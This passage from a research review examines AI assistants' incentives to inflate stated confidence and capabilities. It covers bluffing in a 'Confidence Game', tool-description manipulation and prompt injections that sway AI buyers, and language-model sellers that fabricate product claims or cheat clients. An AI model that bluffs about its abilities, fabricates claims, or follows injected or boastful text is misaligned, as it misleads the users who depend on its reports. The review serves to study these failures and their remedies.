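| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was already overconfident without the game, like most of those in the earlier tests, and the game doubled its overconfidence. Higher reports account for only about 0.035 of the increase, and worse answers account for the other 0.061. Arghal and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt and could not find the cause, so the doubling is weaker evidence of deliberate inflation than it first seems.

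More significantly, the model's confidence reports became less informative in the game. Outside the game, the model was much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game this difference halved. It could report any number from 0 to 1, yet more than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1. Subtracting a fixed amount from those reports would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

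### What the bluffs cost users

In the worked example, the user would get an average of 5.2 per task with honest reports, versus 4 without an assistant, so the assistant can add at most 1.2. Suppose 60% of assistants are honest and the rest always bluff. A user who acts on every high report gets 4.48 and loses 60% of the possible gain. Knowing that some assistants bluff doesn't help her, because she can't tell which reports are false, and ignoring every high report would leave her with only 4.

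If only 20% are honest, a user who believes every report gets 3.76, which is worse than having no assistant. A skeptical user ignores the reports and gets 4. The trusting user loses 1.44, of which skepticism would have saved 0.24. No user can recover the remaining 1.2, because the reports no longer contain the information users need.

Arghal and colleagues made the same calculation using the bluffing rates of gpt-oss-120b. The trusting user lost 68% of the possible gain on average, and 71% of that loss was unrecoverable for any skeptical user who had only the reports and past outcomes. The unrecoverable share rose from 59% when a tenth of assistants were honest to 95% when nine tenths were. With other versions of the prompt, the total loss was as high as 85%.

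They also calculated that if every assistant is strategic, the trusting user does worse than with no assistant unless at least 64% of assistants are able. Her losses shrink as that share rises, but she still loses 36% of the possible gain when all of them are able. Once more than 73% are able, a skeptical user who knows how assistants bluff but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes them, because she turns down too much good work.

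The 68% figure rests partly on an assumption. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round and assumed that strategic assistants would bluff on every hard task in the second, as the theory predicts. About two thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from the second round. Since gpt-oss-120b bluffed less than the theory predicted in the first round, it might also have bluffed less in the second.

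### Longer relationships and real users

Two rounds are enough to show the conflict between the current fee and future trust, and Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for all later ones. Still, a long relationship gives the user many more outcomes to judge by. In the worked example, an honest assistant fails at 10% of the tasks it wins with a high report, and one that always bluffs fails at 46%. The chance of four or more failures in ten such tasks is about 1% for the honest assistant and 75% for the bluffing one. A record of ten tasks is therefore much less ambiguous than a single failure, provided that the model behind the assistant stays the same and the assistant bluffs often enough for the user to notice.

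That calculation assumes a user who keeps count and reasons correctly, as the simulated user in the Confidence Game does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an assistant's record. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI advisor, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently accurate advisor 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate advisor 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

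Even feedback didn't always stop participants from following the advisor. In the first experiment, some participants watched it give four wrong answers in a row. On a fifth question that they felt unsure about, 61% of them still switched to its answer.

These participants could tell that the advisor was often wrong but not why. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average rating of 5.7 to the likelihood that the advisor had made mistakes and 5.9 to the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The second explanation was correct. A strategic assistant relies on this confusion, which can lead users to blame its failures on bad luck or honest error.

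Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, also treat an AI system's stated uncertainty as a move in a repeated game, but their user can check a recommendation before accepting it. In their pilot study of 180 people, according to Arghal and colleagues, feedback on every item and a scoring rule for the users together roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong advice. The AI system in that study followed a fixed rule and had no incentive to exaggerate.

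Bluffs do more harm in the Confidence Game because the user can't check the work and redo it. Suppose that in the worked example she can inspect the result, which lowers her payoff by k, and do the task herself if it is wrong. Her payoff from delegating is then 10 − 2 − k − 6(1 − p). Even if every assistant bluffs, so that p is only 0.54, she gets 5.24 − k, which beats doing the task herself as long as k is less than 1.24. An assistant could therefore be worth using even when its reports are worthless, if its work is easy enough to check. Checking may not stay common, though. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegation can make sense for each person and still wear down the standards of checking that everyone relies on.

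### What a rival would change

The Confidence Game has a single assistant, and the user's only alternative is to do the task herself. The calculations here extend the worked example to two assistants. This extension is an inference, not a result that Arghal and colleagues proved. It assumes that a task that is hard for one assistant may be easy for the other, and that the user picks at random between two equally trusted assistants when both report a high chance of success.

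As with cheap talk, adding a rival in the last round gives a strategic assistant no reason to be honest. If 60% of assistants are honest, adding a rival raises the share of the user's tasks that get at least one high report from 64% to 87%, but the average success rate after a high report is still 67.5%.

| Number of assistants | User's average result if all report honestly | User's average result if strategic assistants always bluff |
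|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| 10 | 6.98 | 4.75 |

Competition makes her better off in both columns, but much less so when assistants bluff. She can almost always find an assistant for which the task is easy if all ten are honest. If they may be bluffing, she always has one to delegate to but doesn't know which to choose.

In earlier rounds, a rival can discourage bluffing. A single assistant in the robust region would still be hired after a failure, because the user prefers it to doing the work herself. Suppose it starts with a 90% chance of being honest, and a second assistant with the same reputation enters in the next round. If the first assistant reports a high chance of success, its reputation falls to 86% after a success and 44% after a failure. Either way, the user will prefer the newcomer whenever the newcomer reports a high chance, which happens 46% of the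 time. A truthful low report would have shown that the first assistant was honest and put it ahead of the newcomer. It will therefore bluff on every hard task only if the current fee matters to it at least 46% as much as the next one. Without a rival, it would bluff no matter how much it valued the next fee.

A rival therefore discourages bluffing most when assistants expect repeat business and users remember who let them down. If rivals split the work equally, now and later, current and future fees shrink in the same proportion, and the temptation to bluff stays the same. Competition could increase that temptation if providers expect customers to leave soon whatever happens, since the current fee is then nearly all they can expect to earn.

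Some systems already rank AI agents by confidence. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction in which an agent's bid for a task rises with its calibrated confidence and falls with its cost, and the highest bid wins. Such an auction depends on accurate confidence figures. If fee-seeking agents could set their own figures, they could win more tasks by raising them.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) studied reputation among several AI agents but left out confidence reports. In its simulated labor market, clients choose agents by price and by a public rating based on past work and test results. Eight language models competed, and gpt-oss-120b won the largest market share, 15%, mostly by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget.

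Knowing its own ability still helped an agent in this market. When Chiu and colleagues prompted agents to compare their public rating with how competitive they really were, average market share rose from 10.2% to 14.8%. The agents used this knowledge to decide which jobs to seek and when to train, so the result doesn't show that telling clients the truth helps an agent. In runs with simpler agents, when each could do many jobs at once, a few with the best ratings took a disproportionate share. Under those conditions, an agent that lost a small lead in reputation could lose many jobs, so having a rival would discipline it more strongly.

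*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a formal study of competing AI providers, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It shows that a user can sometimes do as well with several biased AI models as with one that fully shares her goals. Its example is a doctor who consults models from rival drug companies. Each model favors its maker's drug, but these biases cancel out on average, leaving the doctor's own interest in the patient. The same could happen with assistants that care about the user's result as well as their fees, because only one of them can win each fee. But the strategic assistants in the Confidence Game care only about fees, so none of the user's interest would remain once their rivalry canceled out.

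Timing is another obstacle. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this work to many users and has providers commit in advance to how their models will respond. A strategic assistant in the Confidence Game makes no such commitment and chooses its report after seeing how hard the task is.

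## Agent directories and tool descriptions: when another AI reads the claim

The assistant in the Confidence Game makes a new report for each task, and a person reads it. When an AI agent hands part of a job to another agent, it relies instead on a description that the other agent's provider wrote in advance. The reader is usually a language model, which can apply the same rule to every description and so might be more skeptical than the people in the laboratory games. But a provider may also be able to sway it with a well-chosen sentence.

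### What agent cards and tool descriptions contain

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, one agent finds another by fetching its card from a fixed address on the provider's website or getting it from a directory. The first agent can't see the other's model, tools or plans, so it has to rely mostly on the card. There is no standard directory or fixed vocabulary for skills, so developers either have a language model match tasks to agents or write their own matching rules.

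Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server sends the model a list of tools, and the model picks one. The server's operator supplies the list, just as an agent's provider writes its card. The table compares the two formats. Its sources are Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the card, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification.

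| | Agent card | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | yes | yes |
| Abilities | list of skills, with keywords and optional example requests | only in the description |
| How to call it | addresses and connection types | required inputs |
| Form of the result | media types, such as text or images | optional specification of the output |
| Possible side effects | no field | optional annotations |
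| Version number | yes | no field |
| Signature | optional | no field |
| Success rate | no field | no field |
| Test evidence | no field | no field |
| Expiry date of the claim | no field | no field |

The current versions therefore still have the gaps that Mittal described. Google Cloud's reference comes closest to a performance claim by defining skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", but it sets no minimum success rate and requires no evidence. A provider could add a success rate through an optional extension to the card, though other agents might not be able to read it. Tool lists can include a time limit (five minutes in the specification's example), but it only governs how long a client may reuse its copy of the list.

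*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that the annotations describe risk by indicating whether a tool only reads data, can destroy data, can safely repeat an action or reaches outside its local environment. Under the specification, clients are not supposed to trust even these annotations unless they trust the server.

A client can check some of the other entries by using the agent or tool. If a card lists streaming, meaning the agent sends its answer piece by piece, the first call shows whether this is true. If a weather tool is listed as returning a numeric temperature, the client can check that it got a number, but not that the number is right. Mittal's contract summary, which mixed up the two parties, would pass any format check.

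### What a signed card proves

A provider can sign its card so that clients can detect changes to it. The provider's software puts the text into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, then computes a signature with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the contents. This protects against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their work. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, describes both signing and checking as optional.

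A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved this exact card. Ghumare notes that signing does not establish identity, so the client still has to find out whose key it is and decide whether to trust that organization.

Even when the client knows who signed a card, its skill claims may be false. All five providers in the earlier example could sign a card claiming 100% success, because signing a claim doesn't require it to be true. A signature does make it harder for a provider to later deny making the claim, which could help a court, or a client that keeps records of failures, hold the provider responsible.

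### One added sentence against an identical tool

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested whether unsupported claims affect which tool a model uses. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description, so the model had two tools that did exactly the same thing.

The order of the tools strongly affected which one a model used. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, never correctly used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. For each model, the table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

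| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claim that it is the most effective for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both of these in one sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim that it is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claim that over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Examples of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Six changes combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

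The best-known result, an advantage of more than seven to one, comes from a sentence that combines a claim with an instruction. The claim alone gave the tool an advantage of 4.4 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 3.2 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B. These figures better measure how much a model relies on a tool's claims about its own capabilities, since a model might follow the instruction regardless of the claim.

Faghih and colleagues then tested the combined sentence on ten models, using 658 requests with the two tools listed in both orders. On average, the models correctly used the tool with the sentence in 81.8% of cases and the original tool in 7.3%. The sentence had less effect on ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained to use tools, which correctly used the tool with the sentence in 65.1% of cases and the original in 18.9%. It had the most effect on OpenAI's o4-mini, which never correctly used the original,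 even though it reasons before it answers and the sentence was an unsupported claim. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

Choosing the tool with the boastful description did not harm the user here, because the tools were identical. But if that tool succeeded 60% of the time and a more modestly described one succeeded 90% of the time, a model that chose between them at random would succeed 75% of the time. A model that favored the boastful description by 4.4 to 1 would succeed only about 66% of the time.

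The rival's provider can respond by adding the same sentence for free. Once every provider has added it, the sentence no longer helps the model choose, as cheap-talk theory predicts. The model might then take whichever tool is listed first, as GPT-4.1 usually did when the descriptions matched.

### Fake awards in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave the AI buyers more information. In its simulated market, assistants looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The assistant searched a directory, read the descriptions, asked businesses about prices and facilities, and paid for one of the offers it received.

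Bansal and colleagues then added false or manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. One version listed invented honors, including a mention in the Michelin Guide and a James Beard Award nomination. Another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted a made-up review. A third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more contained prompt injections, text written to look like instructions to the AI reading it.

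Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the manipulative business. The two small models also paid a business more often when it had invented awards or popularity claims.

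GPT-4.1 resisted most false claims in this market, but a plain boast swayed its choice in the tool experiment. The difference may be due to what other information it could get. The two tools had the same function, so even a weak preference could decide between them. In the market, the assistant could ask whether a restaurant had outdoor seating, and an award had no bearing on the answer.

Every model, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favored the first offer it received. The models chose the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its service.

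A longer list of businesses did not help either. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Adding rivals to a directory puts little pressure on providers if the agent reading it doesn't compare the options.

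### How much a claim is worth

A model that always picks the product with the better slogan may be strongly influenced by the slogan or may use it only to break ties. To tell which, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a claim in money. They showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, with one sentence added to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

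The study covers 113,472 trials with seven models and two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines. Buecheler and colleagues varied which product came first and which one had the sentence. They also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. The table gives the results for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

| | "A popular choice" | Best seller, over 10,000 customers | Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts |
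|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

With GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on $130 headphones. A neutral factual sentence also won nearly every choice at equal prices, but it was worth only 2% of the price. This supports the idea that the large ratios in the tool experiment could partly reflect tie-breaking. Relevance also mattered to the result. On a coffee machine, a recommendation was worth about 22% of the price when it came from experts in the right field and about 2% when it came from audio experts.

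The figures for different models are hard to compare because they also depend on how strongly each model reacts to price. With Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation offset a price difference of only 1.6%, but at equal prices every model in the table chose the recommended headphones at least 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet stopped choosing them as soon as they cost slightly more. An easily made claim could therefore still decide which of two equally priced agents it hires. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model left out of the table, barely reacted to price and kept choosing the best seller even at more than twice the price of its rival.

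Buecheler and colleagues treated the added sentences as true, so a model that gave them weight wasn't necessarily making a mistake. But it had no way to check them, and bigger claims usually had a bigger effect. With GPT-4o, claiming 1,000 customers had an effect of 1.3%, about a tenth of the effect of claiming 10,000. The wording also differed in other ways, but a dishonest seller would clearly be tempted to inflate the number.

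Such tactics may hurt every seller if others copy them. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which sellers wrote web pages that made commercial search assistants recommend their products and disparage competitors. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often.

### Whether an AI reader could restore unraveling

An AI reader could in principle be the skeptical receiver that disclosure theory requires. It would need to give no credit for unsupported claims and to treat a missing test result as a sign of low quality. A user could write both rules into her agent's instructions, whereas people in the secret-number game needed many rounds of feedback to learn how to interpret silence.

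More providers could disclose even if only some users had such an agent. In the earlier market where half of users were naive, the provider of the 40% assistant stayed silent because silence was worth 45. If half of those naive users let a skeptical agent choose for them, the naive share falls to 25% and silence is worth 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 37.5. The provider now does better by publishing its 40%, so only the worst assistant's provider stays silent.

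The agent has to apply both rules and treat an unsupported number as a blank. Otherwise, every provider would write 100%. Under the current formats, every standard card and tool description would then count as a blank, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

The reader also has to judge how bad a sign a blank is. As in Dye's model, that depends on how common testing is for that kind of task. An agent told to assume the worst about every blank would wrongly reject many new or untested agents.

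Faghih, Bansal, Buecheler and their colleagues tested how models respond to text that a seller adds, but not whether a model marks down an agent whose provider withholds a result. GPT-4o's preference for products with an extra sentence is weak evidence that it distrusts products without one, because a neutral sentence had much the same effect at equal prices. A direct test would offer a model one agent with a modest, verified success rate and another with no published rate, and vary how common testing is. The preference for first offers may also keep a model from penalizing a missing rate, since a model that accepts the first offer may never compare it with a rival's.

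Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of how each tool has performed for other agents, which a trusted third party or a decentralized system could compile. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain that move in this direction. One supports portable reputations for agents, and the other gives an evaluator a role in each job. Both had seen little use by early 2026.

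## Language models as competing sellers: fabrication, reputation and warranties

The directory experiments measured how AI buyers respond to what sellers write. Other experiments have made language models the sellers, to measure how often they lie and whether ratings or warranties restrain them. These sellers describe electronics, catalog goods and repair-like services rather than their own abilities, so the results apply to capability self-reports only by analogy. The main difference is that a merchant can look up whether a jacket is waterproof, while an assistant often has no accurate estimate of its chance of success. The experiments therefore reveal more about incentives to inflate than about honest error.

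### Training on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a model that learns from customers' choices becomes less truthful even if nobody wants it to. Two small downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon and were told to stay true to the product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different biographies, who each read two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one.

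El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. One version learned to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred, and the other also learned to predict the customers' comments. Both versions wrote pitches for 1,024 new products and competed against the untrained model. GPT-4o checked each pitch for deception, using a question based on the US law against deceptive trade practices. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the second kind of training, the model praised the case's soft silicone, which isn't in the product description.

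| | Share of sales won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, imitation and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, imitation only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, imitation and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The best-known result, a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 points in sales with 5.7% more deceptive pitches, and the other gained 5.9 points with 14.0% more. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three extra deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and found exactly the same rate before and after training in two of the rounds, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

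A second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar traits, gives better evidence. With these customers, the Llama version that learned from comments won 57.1% of sales, and its deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Its deception was higher in every round of checking after training than in any round before training. Average deception rose in all eight comparisons across the two sets of customers, although several increases were no larger than the variation between rounds. The largest relative increase, 57%, was in a Qwen version that sold almost no more than before, so deception didn't simply rise with sales.

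Simulated customers may not choose as people do. El and Zou asked 38 people to compare pitches from the untrained Llama and the version that learned from comments. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same share as the simulated customers. But neither group received the product, so nobody could discover a false claim, return the item or warn others.

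The automated judge, GPT-4o, is a bigger weakness. Human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of 20 pitches, but that is a very small sample when deception is this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors would account for nearly half of the untrained Llama's 2.28% deception rate. It might also flag more pitches after training because they sound more enthusiastic. The experiment gives reason to expect some increase in false claims when a company trains a model on what customers choose, but it doesn't establish how large the increase is.

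### Merchants told to be honest

El and Zou's models rarely lied, even after training, but the language models acting as merchants in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lied most of the time without such training. Each merchant sold goods from a real brand's catalog. It received some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and wrote its own listing. Yang and colleagues counted an added attribute as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it.

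Yang and colleagues told the merchants to include only attributes the product really had. Under competitive pressure, the fabrication rate was still 63 to 80%, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. The researchers describe this as fabrication in a majority of listings, although their formal measure is the share of added attributes that are false.

The merchants were asked to be honest, but they were also given instructions that conflicted with honesty. Under one kind of pressure, they were told that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Under the other, they were told that leaving out a rival's attribute would lose the sale and that they should ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could easily take to include the request for honesty. The result shows that models often follow a strong instruction to win over an instruction to be honest. It does not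 show that a merchant with ordinary instructions would lie as often.

Rewording the honesty instruction rarely helped. Yang and colleagues tried six versions, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics. When the merchants' only objective was to win, fabrication rates ranged from 43 to 93% with an honesty instruction and from 82 to 99% without one. Only a warning about complaints and a lower reputation made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates fell to 48% and 43%. With the same warning, the rate was still 72% for Llama-3.3-70B and 81% for Gemma-3-27B.

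Merchants fabricated very little when they sold something distinctive and much more when many competitors sold nearly the same product. If this carries over to AI assistants, providers would be most tempted to inflate their assistants' capabilities where the assistants are hardest to tell apart.

### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace operator who wants to punish false claims usually doesn't know which claims are false, and relies on complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If the operator lowers a seller's rating for every complaint, honest sellers are punished too.

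Yang and colleagues propose a penalty that ignores a normal level of complaints. In each round, a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share that the marketplace allows without penalty. The marketplace chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because their customers are less suspicious and so less likely to notice a lie.

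Yang and colleagues use λ = 3.6 and τ = 0.075. The forgiven share, τ, fits a market where 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the marketplace forgives up to 1.5 times that rate. The marketplace can estimate the 5% from the sellers with the fewest complaints if enough sellers are honest. It can't estimate λ this way because it never sees which buyers a seller misled. The value 3.6 follows from assuming that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation.

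In this example, two sellers each have a reputation of 0.8, or four stars out of five. One is honest and gets complaints from 5% of buyers, while the other fabricates and gets complaints from 15%. Yang and colleagues give no value for c, so the example uses 0.5. It also assumes that each seller recovers a tenth of its missing reputation every round.

| | Honest seller | Fabricating seller |
|---|---|---|
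| Complaints above the forgiven 7.5% | 0 | 0.075 |
| Severity, 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.146 |
| Recovery | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| New reputation | 0.820 | 0.674 |
| Stars | 4.1 | 3.4 |

With a simple penalty of c × D, the honest seller would lose 0.025 and recover only 0.020. Its reputation would fall until it settled at 0.75, or 3.75 stars, however honest it was. In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under the new penalty, 91% under a strong simple penalty, and 96% under each of three established rating methods. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers.

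Complaints below 7.5% are forgiven, so a seller can exploit this by lying just enough to stay under that limit. A perfectly calculating seller would mislead about 2% of buyers. When Yang and colleagues told language models to try this strategy, the models lied far too much and their reputations collapsed.

The method fails if misled buyers seldom complain. With these settings, a seller that misleads every customer escapes any penalty if no more than 7.5% of them complain.

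### Whether merchants respond to the penalty

A falling reputation protects buyers by reducing a dishonest merchant's sales. Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether it makes the merchant stop lying, and whether the merchant stops to protect its sales or because of something in its instructions that prompts honesty. They compared merchants that could lose reputation for lying with merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote.

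They paired the penalty with a short reflection note. When a merchant's reputation fell, it received a note saying that its last change had lowered its score and sales and that it should reverse that change. The note didn't mention honesty. In a version with memory, the merchant kept seeing a reminder of this lesson for the rest of the run. Other merchants received a placebo note of similar length in the same rounds, which asked them to think about how they organized their listings.

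The placebo had almost no effect, whether or not lying was penalized. The penalty alone also had almost no effect on what merchants wrote, even though they could see their ratings fall. Only the penalty together with the reflection note reduced fabrication. With memory, fabrication fell by 57 percentage points for one of the two downloadable models and 62 for the other, leaving Gemma at 16% and Llama at 20%. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two closed models. Without memory, merchants went back to lying once their reputations recovered.

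Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But the note included an instruction to undo the last change, which had often added a false claim, so the merchants may only have been following that instruction. The placebo can't rule this out because it contained no such instruction. A better test would be to send the same note to merchants whose ratings had fallen for an unrelated reason, such as a late delivery, and see whether they removed true claims as readily as false ones.

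These models were also poor at learning from their own losses. Reputation theory assumes that a seller who loses customers after lying will work out why, but these merchants mostly didn't until a message pointed to the cause. Fabrication stayed near 50% even when they were told in every round how false claims, reputation and sales were linked. A human provider that watches its revenue might learn faster than its sales agent.

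### Adding a warranty

Ratings penalize a dishonest seller later, through lost business, while a warranty can penalize the seller on the same sale. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, with ten sellers and ten buyers all run by GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose the true quality of their products, the quality they advertised and, in half of the markets, whether to attach a warranty. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

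| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high with a warranty, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

A seller put up $8 to offer a warranty on a high-quality claim. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the $8 if it was false. If p is the chance of a challenge, a seller who lies under warranty earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p exceeds one quarter.

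Across five runs of the market with ratings alone, sellers sold low-quality goods as high-quality an average of 45.8 times per run, or in 13% of sales. Across five runs with both ratings and warranties, the average fell to 14.0, or 3% of sales. Sales of genuine high-quality goods rose from 216 to 365, sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' total gain nearly doubled.

The comparison is unfair to ratings, however, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer, and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A seller that cared only about profit would have lied every time, so GPT-4o was much more honest than its incentives required. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well ratings work when customers can go elsewhere.

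The same feature makes the success of warranties harder to explain. Warranties were optional and goods without them sold just as well, so a dishonest seller could have skipped the warranty and kept the $6. The sellers' instructions explained truth warrants and the penalties for misleading claims, and that explanation may have steered GPT-4o toward honesty more than the money did.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers in markets with only ratings about their plans. All said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would discard their identity and start again if they had many bad reviews. They actually did so in about 11 of the 100 opportunities per run.

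In further runs, Lei and colleagues sent the sellers bad financial news. Warranties eliminated false sales when the news was about higher platform fees and nearly eliminated them when it was about debts. When the news was that rivals had cut their prices, there were 8.0 false sales per run with warranties and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Prices in this market were fixed, so the report of a price war alone seems to have weakened the warranties' effect.

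### Why a warranty costs a poor seller more

Grossman argued in 1981 that a warranty can reveal a product's quality because offering one costs more for sellers whose products fail more often. This works even if buyers can't check quality before they buy, as long as they can prove a failure afterwards.

The five assistants from the disclosure example show how. Suppose a successful task is worth $10 to a user, and each provider charges $9 per task and spends $4 running its assistant. If every provider also pays the user $10 for each failure, she gains $1 whether the task succeeds or fails, so she doesn't need to know the success rate of the assistant she picks.

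| Success rate | Average payout per task | Provider's profit if every user claims | Provider's profit if a quarter of users claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 | −$3 | $3.00 |
| 40% | $6 | −$1 | $3.50 |
| 60% | $4 | $1 | $4.00 |
| 80% | $2 | $3 | $4.50 |
| 100% | $0 | $5 | $5.00 |

If every disappointed user claims, the two worst providers lose money and have to withdraw the warranty or improve their assistants. If only a quarter do, even the worst provider can afford the same warranty as the best, so users can no longer learn much from the warranty. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the problem of buyers who don't seek redress.

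Such a warranty, like the charge for failures described earlier, also gives the provider of a sincerely overconfident assistant a reason to measure the assistant's true success rate.

### Services that the buyer cannot judge

AI assistants sell services, and their users may be unable to judge the work even afterwards. Erlei and Meub (2026) studied this situation in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using GPT-5.1 as both experts and clients. A client had a small or a big problem but didn't know which. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, and an expensive one solved both. The expert knew what the client needed and could provide the cheap treatment while charging for the expensive one. An AI provider could similarly send a hard task to a cheaper model.

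In markets without rules, GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal tried to cheat almost every time, as did those told to maximize their own payoff. In repeated markets, Erlei and Meub let some clients recognize individual experts and remember their past results with each one. This made little difference to the experts' honesty; those with no stated goal intended to provide too little treatment about six percentage points less often.

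The AI clients were partly responsible, because they looked mainly at prices and kept returning to experts who cheated them, so a bad reputation didn't deter experts from cheating. When experts were told to maximize their own payoff, clients who could recognize them earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds, compared with $160 for clients who couldn't. Clients would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

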